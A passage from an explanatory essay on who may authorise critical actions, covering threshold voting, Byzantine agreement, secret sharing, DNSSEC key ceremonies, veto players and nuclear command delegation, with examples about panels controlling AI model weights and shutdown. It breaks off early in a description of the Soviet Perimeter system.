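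Cryptographers call this the Q² condition. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* gives the general form: a structure is Qᵏ if no k of its sets together include every node. If the threat model only limits the number of corrupt nodes to t, then two sets of size t must not include all n nodes, so n must be at least 2t + 1.

For the five officers, the largest listed sets were {A, B, C} for the minister, {D} for the court and {E} for the legislature. No two of these sets include all five officers, so a suitable rule exists. But it can't be a k-of-5 rule, because the minister can release the weights through his own officers if the threshold is three or less, and can stop every release if it is three or more.

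Requiring approval from two of the three appointing blocs works. A, B and C form the minister's bloc, which approves when two of them do, and D and E are each a bloc of one. The minister's bloc cannot release anything alone, and if his officers all refuse, D and E can go ahead without them. The panel can run this as a weighted vote in which A, B and C have one vote each, D and E have two each, and a release needs four of the seven votes.

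Any two winning coalitions must share a member so that they can't issue contradictory orders. If the designer had used the looser rule from the proof, under which any group not on the list wins, A and D could have ordered a release while B and E ordered the deletion of the same weights. *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures* states the requirement that any two sets outside the adversary structure overlap as the mirror image of Q². The weighted vote meets this condition because two groups with no member in common can't both have four of the seven votes.

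The test can also show that no voting rule will work for a given panel. Suppose the designer also fears a foreign service that could bribe any two officers. The list then includes {D, E} as well as {A, B, C}, and together they contain all five officers. No voting rule among these five can withstand both adversaries, so she has to change the panel. She could add a sixth officer, F, appointed by a national academy, and let any three of the six release the weights unless the minister appointed all three. The minister's officers can't meet that rule on their own, and D, E and F can act without them. Two bribed officers are too few to release anything, and the other four can act without them.

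### Agreement when some nodes lie

All this assumes everyone sees the same votes. If the officers learn each other's votes only through private messages, a deceptive officer can give different colleagues different accounts, and the two-set condition is no longer enough.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses a case in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Some of these people, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

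With one commander and two lieutenants, one of the three a traitor, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants, X and Y, to attack. Y is the traitor and tells X that the order was to retreat. X has heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Y, and he must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders X to attack and Y to retreat. Each lieutenant honestly reports his order to the other. X has heard the same two messages as before, so he attacks. Y has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from X, so he retreats by the same reasoning. The two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things, and further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep telling the same lies.

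A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant has the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same result. In general, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants, which is four for one traitor and seven for two.

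The general version is the three-set condition, Q³, which requires that no three sets in the adversary structure together contain every node. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* credits Hirt and Maurer with extending earlier results on joint computation from limits of a third and a half of the players to the three-set and two-set conditions.

The five officers fail this stricter test because {A, B, C}, {D} and {E} together include all of them. They are in effect three generals, one of whom may be a traitor. If the appointers are the only adversaries, the panel passes once F joins, because F forms a fourth bloc.

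Signed messages are an easier solution. Lamport and his colleagues also showed that if nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive within a known time, loyal participants can agree no matter how many traitors there are. In the example, Y couldn't claim the commander had ordered a retreat without showing the signed order. The officers could vote in one room, or sign their votes in a log they can all read.

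Signatures don't remove the 3f + 1 requirement when messages can be delayed indefinitely. A participant can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f of the n participants may be traitors who never answer. But the f participants who haven't replied might be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the replies received could be lies. The honest replies, at least n − 2f of them, have to outnumber those f lies, so n must be greater than 3f. The requirement matters more for computer networks than for five people who can telephone each other.

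### Splitting a key among several holders

*Secret sharing* mathematically enforces the rule for which groups can act, by splitting a key so that only a winning coalition can reassemble it. A written rule alone doesn't stop someone who already has access.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security illustrated the idea with a circle. If each holder gets a point on the circumference, any three of them can work out the radius, which is the secret. However, two holders who compare their points learn that the radius is at least half the distance between them, so this version leaks. The scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979 doesn't. Here it splits the secret number 7 among the five officers so that any three can recover it:

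1. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, chooses a prime number larger than any possible secret, here 17. All arithmetic wraps around at 17, as on a clock with 17 hours, so 33 becomes 16.
2. The dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 3 and 5, and uses them to write f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². A threshold of k needs k − 1 random numbers.
3. A gets f(1) = 15, B gets f(2) = 16, C gets f(3) = 10, D gets f(4) = 14 and E gets f(5) = 11. The dealer then destroys the secret and the random numbers.
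4. Any three officers can reconstruct the curve and read off f(0), which is the secret. For A, B and C, the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which gives 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. Other trios use different multipliers.

If A and B try this without C, they can work out only that the secret is C's number minus 3. C's number could be anything from 0 to 16, so every possible secret fits their numbers equally well, and more computing power wouldn't help them narrow it down.

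In this example, the minister controls the three officers who recovered the secret. Shamir's scheme enforces whatever rule the designer chose, even a bad one. To require two of the three blocs, the dealer can issue seven shares with a threshold of four, giving one each to A, B and C and two each to D and E.

A holder may also submit a false share. If C hands in 11 instead of 10, the formula gives 8, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. With all five shares, the officers could find the false one, because the other four lie on a single curve and no other set of four does. Correcting e false shares takes at least k + 2e shares. If f holders may be corrupt, k must be at least f + 1 to keep the secret from them, so correcting all their false shares takes at least 3f + 1 shares, the same number as in the generals' problem.

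The dealer also knows the whole secret before splitting it, and so can misuse it alone. Modern systems often avoid this by having the holders generate the key together. Each holder can then contribute a partial decryption, so nobody ever assembles the full key.

### The lost key at the IACR

Helios, the voting system of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, has no dealer. As heise online's *WTF* explains, each trustee generates a public and a private key. The original rule required all three private keys, so the trustees could act only together, and any one of them could block.

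The election was for three directors and four officers. Voting ran from October 17 to November 16, 2025, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, which quotes the association's statement at length. Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, could not. Outsiders could confirm from the public Helios page that a share was missing, but not why. The association announced a new election from November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

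The association could have chosen a less extreme trade-off between collusion and lockout. The table below uses the same invented probabilities as before, a 5% chance of capture and a 10% chance of absence for each trustee.

| Rule | Trustees needed to decrypt | Trustees needed to block | Chance of wrongful decryption | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (original) | 3 | 1 | 0.013% | 27% |
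| 2 of 3 (rerun) | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

With a fourth trustee, the association could have kept its promise that no two trustees could collude and still survived the loss of one key. With five trustees and a threshold of three, the risks from collusion and lost keys are both lower than under the rule the association adopted for the rerun. Another comment on Schneier on Security recommended three of five, on the grounds that the number of trustees should be one more than twice the number of possible colluders. This is the two-set condition for interchangeable nodes, and it means that two colluders can neither read the votes nor void the election.

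The association's statement says that using the three election committee members as trustees followed its bylaws, so a larger group might have needed a rule change. The software was also an obstacle. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the speakers said that Helios itself didn't support two-of-three decryption, though one was fairly sure that other people's modified versions did. Another said that threshold cryptography has at best made things possible and has never made them easier.

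### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers check whether an answer is genuine. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root zone's *key signing key* is at the top. Anyone who misused this key could in principle make false answers look genuine across the internet. If nobody could use it, the signatures that depend on it would eventually expire.

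ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key signing key through its IANA function. The company Verisign manages the shorter-lived keys that sign the root zone from day to day. Staff and community representatives usually meet four times a year to sign three months' worth of these keys (IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*). Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys a month or two beforehand (CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023)). The key signing key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering (APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025)).

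Volunteers from the internet community hold the credentials for the DNSSEC root key. Fourteen took part in the first key ceremony, in June 2010 (CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010)). According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, the current practice statement requires the credentials of three of the seven Crypto Officers to activate the key for normal use. Recovering certain master material, which would matter if the usual equipment were lost, requires five of the seven Recovery Key Share Holders.

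An ordinary ceremony needs three of seven Crypto Officers and stops only if five are missing, while a recovery needs five of seven share holders and stops if three are missing. If each person again has a 10% chance of being unavailable and a 5% chance of being corrupt, the ceremony has a 0.02% chance of paralysis and a 0.38% chance that enough officers are corrupt to act. For a recovery, the chances are 2.6% and 0.0006%. It makes sense to favour availability for a routine job that volunteers must travel to every few months, and secrecy for an emergency procedure that people may never need. Four Crypto Officers attended the April 2025 ceremony, according to one of them in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, so one could have dropped out without stopping it.

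Three officers are not a winning coalition. If they were, a 0.38% risk would be uncomfortably high for such a key. The officers' credentials are in safe deposit boxes, and IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two keys for each box, the officer's own and a guard key that the ceremony administrator holds. The administrator is a staff member and may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal witness, a form of the two-person rule. A corrupt group would therefore need both volunteers and staff.

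The extra protection makes paralysis more likely. No box can be opened without the guard key, so that key is a cut set of size one: its absence alone would block that day's ceremony. The timetable makes this less serious. The ceremony of July 16, 2025 signed keys for the quarter beginning October 1, eleven weeks later, and the other recent ceremonies on IANA's list took place at least six weeks before the quarter they covered. If a key goes missing, there should be time to replace a lock and try again.

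BTW Media describes threshold control as a narrow protection that stops one compromised credential or one person's decision from activating the key. It doesn't guarantee that the officers are signing the right file. If someone replaced Verisign's file with a false one, officers could activate the key for it in good faith, much as the five officers might rely on a false summary from their analyst. Verisign's staff attend the ceremonies and can check that the file is theirs. External auditors also attend, and IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs afterwards (IANA's *DNSSEC Information*).

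## What a veto protects and what it costs

The administrator who keeps the guard key at the DNS ceremonies has a veto, but using it does little harm because the group can meet again before anyone needs the new signatures. A veto does far more harm where a decision can't safely wait, and more still where somebody can buy the veto.

### Vetoes, votes, delays and the agenda

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. Any coalition that can change the policy must include every veto player. An officer under a three-of-five rule has a vote but no veto, because any three of the others can act without her.

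Several weaker rights resemble a veto. A right of *delay* is temporary. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent. A right to be *consulted* obliges the decision-maker to listen, but not to agree. The power to set the *agenda* also differs from a veto, since its holder chooses which proposals the others can accept or reject. The book chapter *Veto Players* describes political systems by how many veto players they have, what those players want, and which of them can make proposals.

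In practice, the right to delay, advise or set the agenda can become a veto. A month's delay defeats a proposal that is only useful this week. Advice becomes a veto if the decision-maker won't act against it. Before the Challenger launch, for example, a NASA engineer said he wouldn't go against the contractor's advice. A chair who alone controls the agenda can block a proposal by never putting it to a vote.

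### Why some vetoes add nothing

Tsebelis's theory predicts how much change a set of veto players will allow. Suppose a company tests every new AI model for 10 days before release and can change that period only if its veto players agree. Each accepts any proposal closer to her ideal than the current 10 days. A safety director who wants 30 days would accept anything between 10 and 50, because both limits are 20 days from her ideal. A product director who wants 20 days would accept anything between 10 and 30.

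| Ideal testing periods of the veto players | Changes they all accept |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Between 10 and 50 |
| 30 and 20 | Between 10 and 30 |
| 30, 25 and 20 | Between 10 and 30 |
| 30 and 14 | Between 10 and 18 |
| 30 and 5 | None |

Adding the product director shrinks the range, and it shrinks further if her ideal moves away from the safety director's. Adding a third director who wants 25 days doesn't change the range. For example, anyone whose ideal is above 19 days, the midpoint between 10 and 28, prefers a 28-day proposal to the present rule. The directors who want 20 and 30 days are both above that midpoint, so anyone whose ideal is between theirs is too.

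The number of vetoes is therefore misleading unless we also know what their holders want. If the minister's three officers all think alike, they are in effect one veto player. The third director may even make things worse. She adds no protection, because she blocks no proposal that the others would accept, but she alone can still paralyse the system if she falls ill, loses her password or takes a bribe.

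With the same vetoes in place, the outcome within the accepted range depends on who sets the agenda. The safety director can get almost 30 days if she makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but if the product director makes the offer instead, she gets her 20.

When a decision involves two issues, a divided chamber with a veto may accept changes that a united one would refuse. Tsebelis gives the example of three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets by majority vote. Unless their ideal budgets lie on a straight line, some majority can always agree to replace the present budget.

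Tsebelis thinks whether stable policy is good depends on whether people like the present policy. He argues that an inability to change policy makes governments less stable in parliamentary systems and endangers the regime in presidential ones. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, finds the basic idea plausible because people with a veto will use it to further their interests. However, an analyst has to establish those interests beforehand. Otherwise she can explain any deadlock afterwards by saying the players must have been far apart.

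### How many people should have to agree?

Buchanan and Tullock, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), weigh the protection against its price. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. Her *external costs* are the losses she expects when others decide against her interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she would refuse anything that harmed her. Her *decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as more people have to agree. If K people out of N must agree, the best rule is the K with the lowest total:

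total cost(K) = external costs(K) + decision costs(K)

Reaching a decision takes much more bargaining as the required vote approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, its supporters can turn to someone else when one person demands too much. If it needs all ten, nobody can be replaced, so each person can hold out for most of the gain.

In an invented example, ten people face external costs of (10 − K)² and decision costs of 72/(11 − K), both in thousands of dollars.

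| People who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 9 | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 10 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The best rule here is seven out of ten. If the external costs were ten times as high, the best rule would be nine out of ten, and unanimity would be best only if they were more than 36 times as high. Buchanan and Tullock's own curves are also hypothetical, so they can't be used to choose a specific threshold. But they do support the conclusions that decisions which could deprive people of their property deserve stricter rules than routine ones, and that there is nothing special about a simple majority.

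The most doubtful premise is that unanimity reduces external costs to zero. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the owner can veto a ban and the harm continues. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock reply that the neighbours could pay the owner to install a filter. If the smoke costs them more than the filter would, everyone should accept the deal. They also count a failure to act together as a cost. But they acknowledge that the deal is certain only if bargaining is free. The neighbours also have to pay for clean air only because the existing rules favour the owner.

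Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that no voting rule can free people from the power of others. Under a strict rule of consent, he remarks, one person could keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child went unfed. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made a similar complaint, calling the unanimity rule a "fallacious support for the status quo" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*).

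The argument also assumes that the person choosing a rule doesn't know her future position, which is often untrue. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition already has a clear advantage. A minister who has appointed three of the five officers knows which side he will be on, so his preference for a rule is not evidence that the rule is fair or safe.

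### Vetoes over starting and vetoes over stopping

Rae's objection depends on the *default*, which is what happens if nobody agrees on anything. A veto protects people only when the default is safe. Tsebelis usually writes of the "status quo", but says "default solution" would be more accurate, because things may get worse if nobody acts.

The five officers might also decide when to switch an AI model on and off. Requiring all five to agree is a cautious rule for switching it on. If switching it off also takes all five, every officer has a veto over stopping, and one careless or bribed officer can keep a dangerous model running. To protect against a dangerous model, the designer has to require all five to agree to start it and let any one of them stop it.

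This arrangement makes sabotage easy, because one corrupt officer can shut the model down. That may be acceptable for a chatbot. If the model controls a hospital's power supply, shutting it down is the dangerous act and should require more approvals than keeping it running.

A designer can also make permission expire, so that continuing requires fresh approval. Knut Wicksell, an economist whose proposal Rae analyses, wanted to require unanimous consent to increase public spending or even to sustain it. Expiry dates make sense for emergency powers, which a ruler might otherwise keep forever. But if a fire brigade's budget needed unanimous renewal, one holdout could leave a city without firefighters.

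The power to veto a decision to stop something also attracts outsiders who profit if it continues. Rae quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning, in *Federalist 22*, about a country that needs peace while its ally wants to keep fighting. If a minority can block decisions, Hamilton wrote, the ally can use bribes to "tie up the hands of government from making peace".

### The liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth had a similar problem. From the mid-17th to the late 18th century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session and cancel every law it had already passed by shouting "I do not allow!" The nobles justified this *liberum veto*, or free veto, by arguing that they were all equal, and it was also a check on the king. Historians credit Władysław Siciński with using it first, in 1652, during a major uprising.

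Neighbouring powers, chiefly Russia and Prussia, found they could prevent reform by paying a single deputy. They wanted a weak Commonwealth, and a Sejm that passed nothing could not raise taxes or enlarge the army. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any legislation.

Unanimity makes this kind of bribery very cheap. To block a law in an assembly of 150 deputies, a foreign power would have to buy 75 of them under majority rule, but only the cheapest one under the liberum veto. If each deputy has an independent 1% chance of being for sale, the chance that at least one is for sale is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%.

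An *override* makes a veto harder to capture without abolishing it. If two-thirds of the 150 deputies could overrule an objection, a foreign power would need 51 of them to sustain it. But an override also removes the veto's protection against a large majority, which may be the group a minority fears. For the five officers, an override by any four would be safer than one by any three, because the minister controls three.

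The scope of the liberum veto made it even more destructive. A deputy who objected to one tax could cancel all the unrelated laws passed in that session. If his veto had covered only the tax, the laws no one objected to would have survived, and a foreign power would have had to pay a deputy to veto each reform it disliked. But one deputy could still have kept the army small.

The Poles could get around the veto by convening the Sejm as a *confederation*, which decided by majority and which a single deputy could not break up. The Great Sejm of 1788–1792 met in this form, and its Constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the neighbouring powers had divided up the whole country. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline. That seems right, but its neighbours could invade as well as bribe deputies,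 so abolishing the veto earlier might not have saved the country.

### Measuring power in the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. *The Security Council* reprints Article 27 of the UN Charter, under which a decision on a non-procedural matter needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. In practice, the Council doesn't treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Any nine votes are enough for a procedural decision.

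The exception for procedure came from a bargain at the Yalta Conference in February 1945. According to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Security Council*, the Soviet delegation wanted a veto that could stop the Council from discussing a matter. Under the compromise, a permanent member can block action but not debate. The other members can therefore discuss the matter in public, and a state that blocks action has to do so openly.

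The Security Council's voting rule is equivalent to a weighted vote (Wolfram Demonstrations Project, *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council*). Each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a decision needs 39 of the 45. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members have only 38. A permanent member has seven times as many votes as an elected one, but the two standard measures of voting power give quite different ratios.

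| Index | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10 to 1 |

For the Shapley–Shubik index, as *Voting power indices* explains, one lines up the members in every possible order and notes whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An elected member does this only by arriving ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the members who came before and 6! for those who come after, out of 15! orders in total:

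84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.00186, or 0.19%.

The ten elected members together have about 1.9%, and the five permanent members divide the remaining 98.1% equally.

The Banzhaf index is based on the number of winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left, regardless of the order of arrival. The Council has 848 winning coalitions, and each permanent member is critical in all of them. Each elected member is critical only in the 84 winning coalitions of exactly nine that include it. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080, so a permanent member's share is 848/5,080 and an elected member's is 84/5,080.

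The results differ because the Shapley–Shubik index gives much more weight to large coalitions. The coalition of all fifteen members accounts for about a third of a permanent member's score, while the 210 coalitions of nine together account for about 2%. The Banzhaf index counts every coalition equally, so elected members, who can change the outcome only in coalitions of nine, score much higher on it. The Banzhaf index suits members who vote independently, and the Shapley–Shubik index suits members who bargain over how to divide a gain.

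Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* gives similar values and describes the Council before 1965, when it had six elected members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution. Each elected member then had 0.22% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The 1965 enlargement raised the elected members' combined share but slightly reduced the share of each.

Neither index measures how often the Council can act, because each divides power into shares that always add up to 100%. If all fifteen members voted by tossing coins, a proposal would pass 2.6% of the time. Without the vetoes, if any nine votes were enough, it would pass 30% of the time. These figures compare the two rules but don't predict how often real proposals pass, because governments don't vote at random and the permanent members agree on plenty of routine business.

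Action against a major military power could start a much larger war, and the veto makes it very unlikely that the Council will order it. But a war already under way continues by default, so a veto that blocks Council action also prevents the Council from stopping the war.

### One binding veto or seven approvals

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding vetoes over military uses of AI research. It argues that ethics statements and impact assessments identify risks without giving anyone the power to act on them. A university committee could block the transfer or deployment of research, though not inquiry or publication, and only on grounds listed in advance, such as credible military integration or violations of international law. People from the communities at risk would sit on the committee and could block projects rather than only comment on them.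 Researchers could appeal, and the rules would protect objectors from retaliation.

Sahoo and colleagues' most useful precedent is the institutional review board, which must approve federally funded research on human subjects in the United States before it begins. At that stage, inaction is usually the safe default. However, these boards have no authority over how others later use the published results, which is what Sahoo and colleagues want to control.

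Their mathematical model adds little support because they simply assume that a veto raises the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce to 100%. Without a veto, they set that share at αⁿ⁻¹/n for a chain of n actors, where α is each actor's chance of coordinating. With six actors and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%.

The scope of the proposed veto also needs clarifying. A sample grant condition in the paper requires committee review before publication, which the main argument excludes. If the committee could block work at that stage, it could hold up ordinary science as well as weapons. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile actors might capture the committee.

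Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, creating too many vetoes. It criticises an unnamed consultancy's plan for governing AI within companies through at least seven committees or other oversight bodies. The article calls the result a "veto chain", in which any objection halts progress and nobody has the authority or incentive to say yes. Each committee may also assume that another has checked the proposal carefully, so even seven approvals may involve very little scrutiny.

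The arithmetic supports the complaint about delay. If seven committees each independently approve a sound proposal 90% of the time, it passes all seven only 48% of the time. If each committee meets monthly and waits for the one before it, approval takes about three and a half months on average. According to the article, a hospital or a bank may still want this friction, provided it chooses it deliberately.

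Both sides object to long chains in which everyone can disclaim responsibility, and their remedies are compatible. A company could name one executive who decides, give one committee a veto over a short list of acts, and let everybody else advise. Outsiders would then know whom to blame when an act is approved or blocked.

A deadline would stop the committee from blocking a proposal by delaying, but the company has to decide whether silence counts as approval or refusal. If it counts as approval, an applicant can overload the committee with paperwork and wait for the deadline to pass. If it counts as refusal, an absent committee blocks the proposal without having decided to. Silence could reasonably count as approval for a trial that the company can end at any time. For a transfer that nobody can reverse, it should count as refusal, and the case should pass automatically to a substitute committee.

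Written reasons would make it harder to veto a project for a bribe or a favour, because an appeal body could compare the reasons with the listed grounds for a veto. They wouldn't stop a skilled liar, who could find a plausible ground for almost any objection. Signed reasons would also expose members to coercion, so the committee may do better to publish its reasons jointly and disclose individual votes only to the appeal body.

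## Who may act when the centre is lost or time is short

A substitute committee can take over a stalled case if the case can wait a few weeks. If a decision is due within ten minutes, or the attack that caused the emergency has also killed the committee, somebody has to act without the usual approvals. *Delegation* gives a subordinate the power in advance, *succession* passes it on when its holder is gone, and *emergency authority* relaxes the normal rule for a time. Each takes effect when a condition is met, such as "nobody can reach the president", and the person who judges whether it has been met may gain power as a result.

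Making no arrangement for losing the centre is dangerous too. If only one person can order a counterattack, an enemy has a reason to kill that person first. Nuclear commanders have worked on both problems since the 1940s and have tried most of the available solutions.

### Always when ordered, never otherwise

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem in nuclear command the *always/never dilemma*. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never without a legal order. Extra locks and approvals help prevent a wrongful launch, but they increase the risk of paralysis when a legitimate order comes. Scott Sagan wrote that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage reprinted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

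The dilemma does not cover every wrongful action, because a legal order to start a disastrous war meets both of its requirements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past American reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and accidents, while current proposals are meant to stop an unwise first strike by the president.

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. After subtracting the time needed for detection, communication and launch, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

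The command system is also a target, because destroying it could paralyse the forces (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). An enemy who did so wouldn't have to find every missile. In 2018 the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response even to non-nuclear attacks on its command and warning systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) called this an unwelcome departure from earlier policy.

### Two keys and a coded lock

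Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. For American land-based missiles, two officers in an underground launch centre check an order against codes from a safe, then turn their keys at the same moment (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). This prevents a launch by one deranged or bribed officer, but either officer can stop the crew from launching by refusing or collapsing.

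The Air Force has its missile crews launch by vote. Five crews serve each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch. If each officer has a 10% chance of failing to act, one crew fails 19% of the time, but the squadron fails only about 0.6% of the time. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would launch even if six officers refused. That is true if the six make up three whole crews, but four officers from different crews could prevent a launch, because each refusal stops a crew from voting and only one vote would be left.

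The officers underground also don't know why the president gave the order. They can check that it is authentic, but not whether it is lawful or sensible, so the rule gives almost no protection against a bad order from the president.

Two guards can still conspire, and an ally's soldiers could seize a weapon based in their country. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. For land-based missiles today, the launch order contains the unlocking codes. The locks stop a thief or a rebellious crew from using a weapon, but they also stop a loyal crew if the people who hold the codes are dead.

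The people responsible for ensuring that nuclear weapons can always be launched when ordered tend to resist locks, because locks can delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, said the Air Force had long kept its unlocking code at eight zeros to prevent such delays. The Air Force has denied this. Submarines can lose contact with the shore, and their crews could technically launch without outside codes until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle.

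### One person who can say yes

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, an arrangement called *sole authority*. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948. The rule began as a way to prevent nuclear use, because Truman's priority was to restrain overzealous generals. During the Cold War, its defenders came to justify it mainly by the need to act quickly. Wellerstein (2020) finds that a single head of state appears to hold this authority in practically every nuclear-armed country.

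Giving the president sole authority to order a nuclear strike removes the risk that a general will start a nuclear war on his own, or that a committee will still be debating when missiles land. It also makes the president a single point of failure for wrongful use. The Congressional Research Service says that the president needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Advisers may join an emergency call, but the president can ignore their advice.

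Without a successor or a delegate, losing the president would also paralyse the system. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes along with the card he needed to prove his identity to the command centre, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. Bill Clinton's card was reportedly missing for months.

### Eisenhower's letters to his commanders

In the 1950s, American early warning and communications were so poor that a president might have died before he could give an order. At a meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had.

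That April, Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions for senior commanders who had no time or means to reach him. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, obtained these instructions after an appeal.

Eisenhower tried to keep the delegation of nuclear authority narrow. A 1957 draft limited the size and number of weapons and the targets to what was necessary, and required commanders to report to him immediately after using them (summarised in President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*). Commanders of American forces in the Atlantic had to warn their bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets (Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*).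 A president who regained contact could therefore still stop a bomber, but not a missile that had been launched.

Eisenhower also worried that commanders would pass the power further down without his approval, as another National Security Archive document shows. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command as an analyst around 1960, later reported that the admiral in charge had done this, giving similar authority to subordinates who regularly lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. The headquarters itself lost contact with Washington for part of most days, so a condition meant for the middle of a nuclear war was routinely met in peacetime.

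Delegating nuclear launch authority in advance means an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. In January 1961, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions delegating this authority in place.

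From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance told commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the US president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson agreed, and among other changes he told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

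Later presidents withdrew the remaining delegations, the last formal one apparently in 1992, though the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed years later. Better equipment made the withdrawal possible. The United States now keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes if the Pentagon's is destroyed, and another type of aircraft can pass launch orders to missiles, submarines and bombers. Because the president's order can reach the forces by several routes, fewer people need the power to give one. Where a country can afford the equipment, this seems better than delegation, because it doesn't add people who could decide to start a war.

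Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when, early in a crisis, they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons. A country with fragile communications may still see no alternative, because the longer it waits, the greater the risk that the message never arrives.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know comes from former insiders such as Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, so the details are uncertain. In the usual account, it worked like this:

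1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis.
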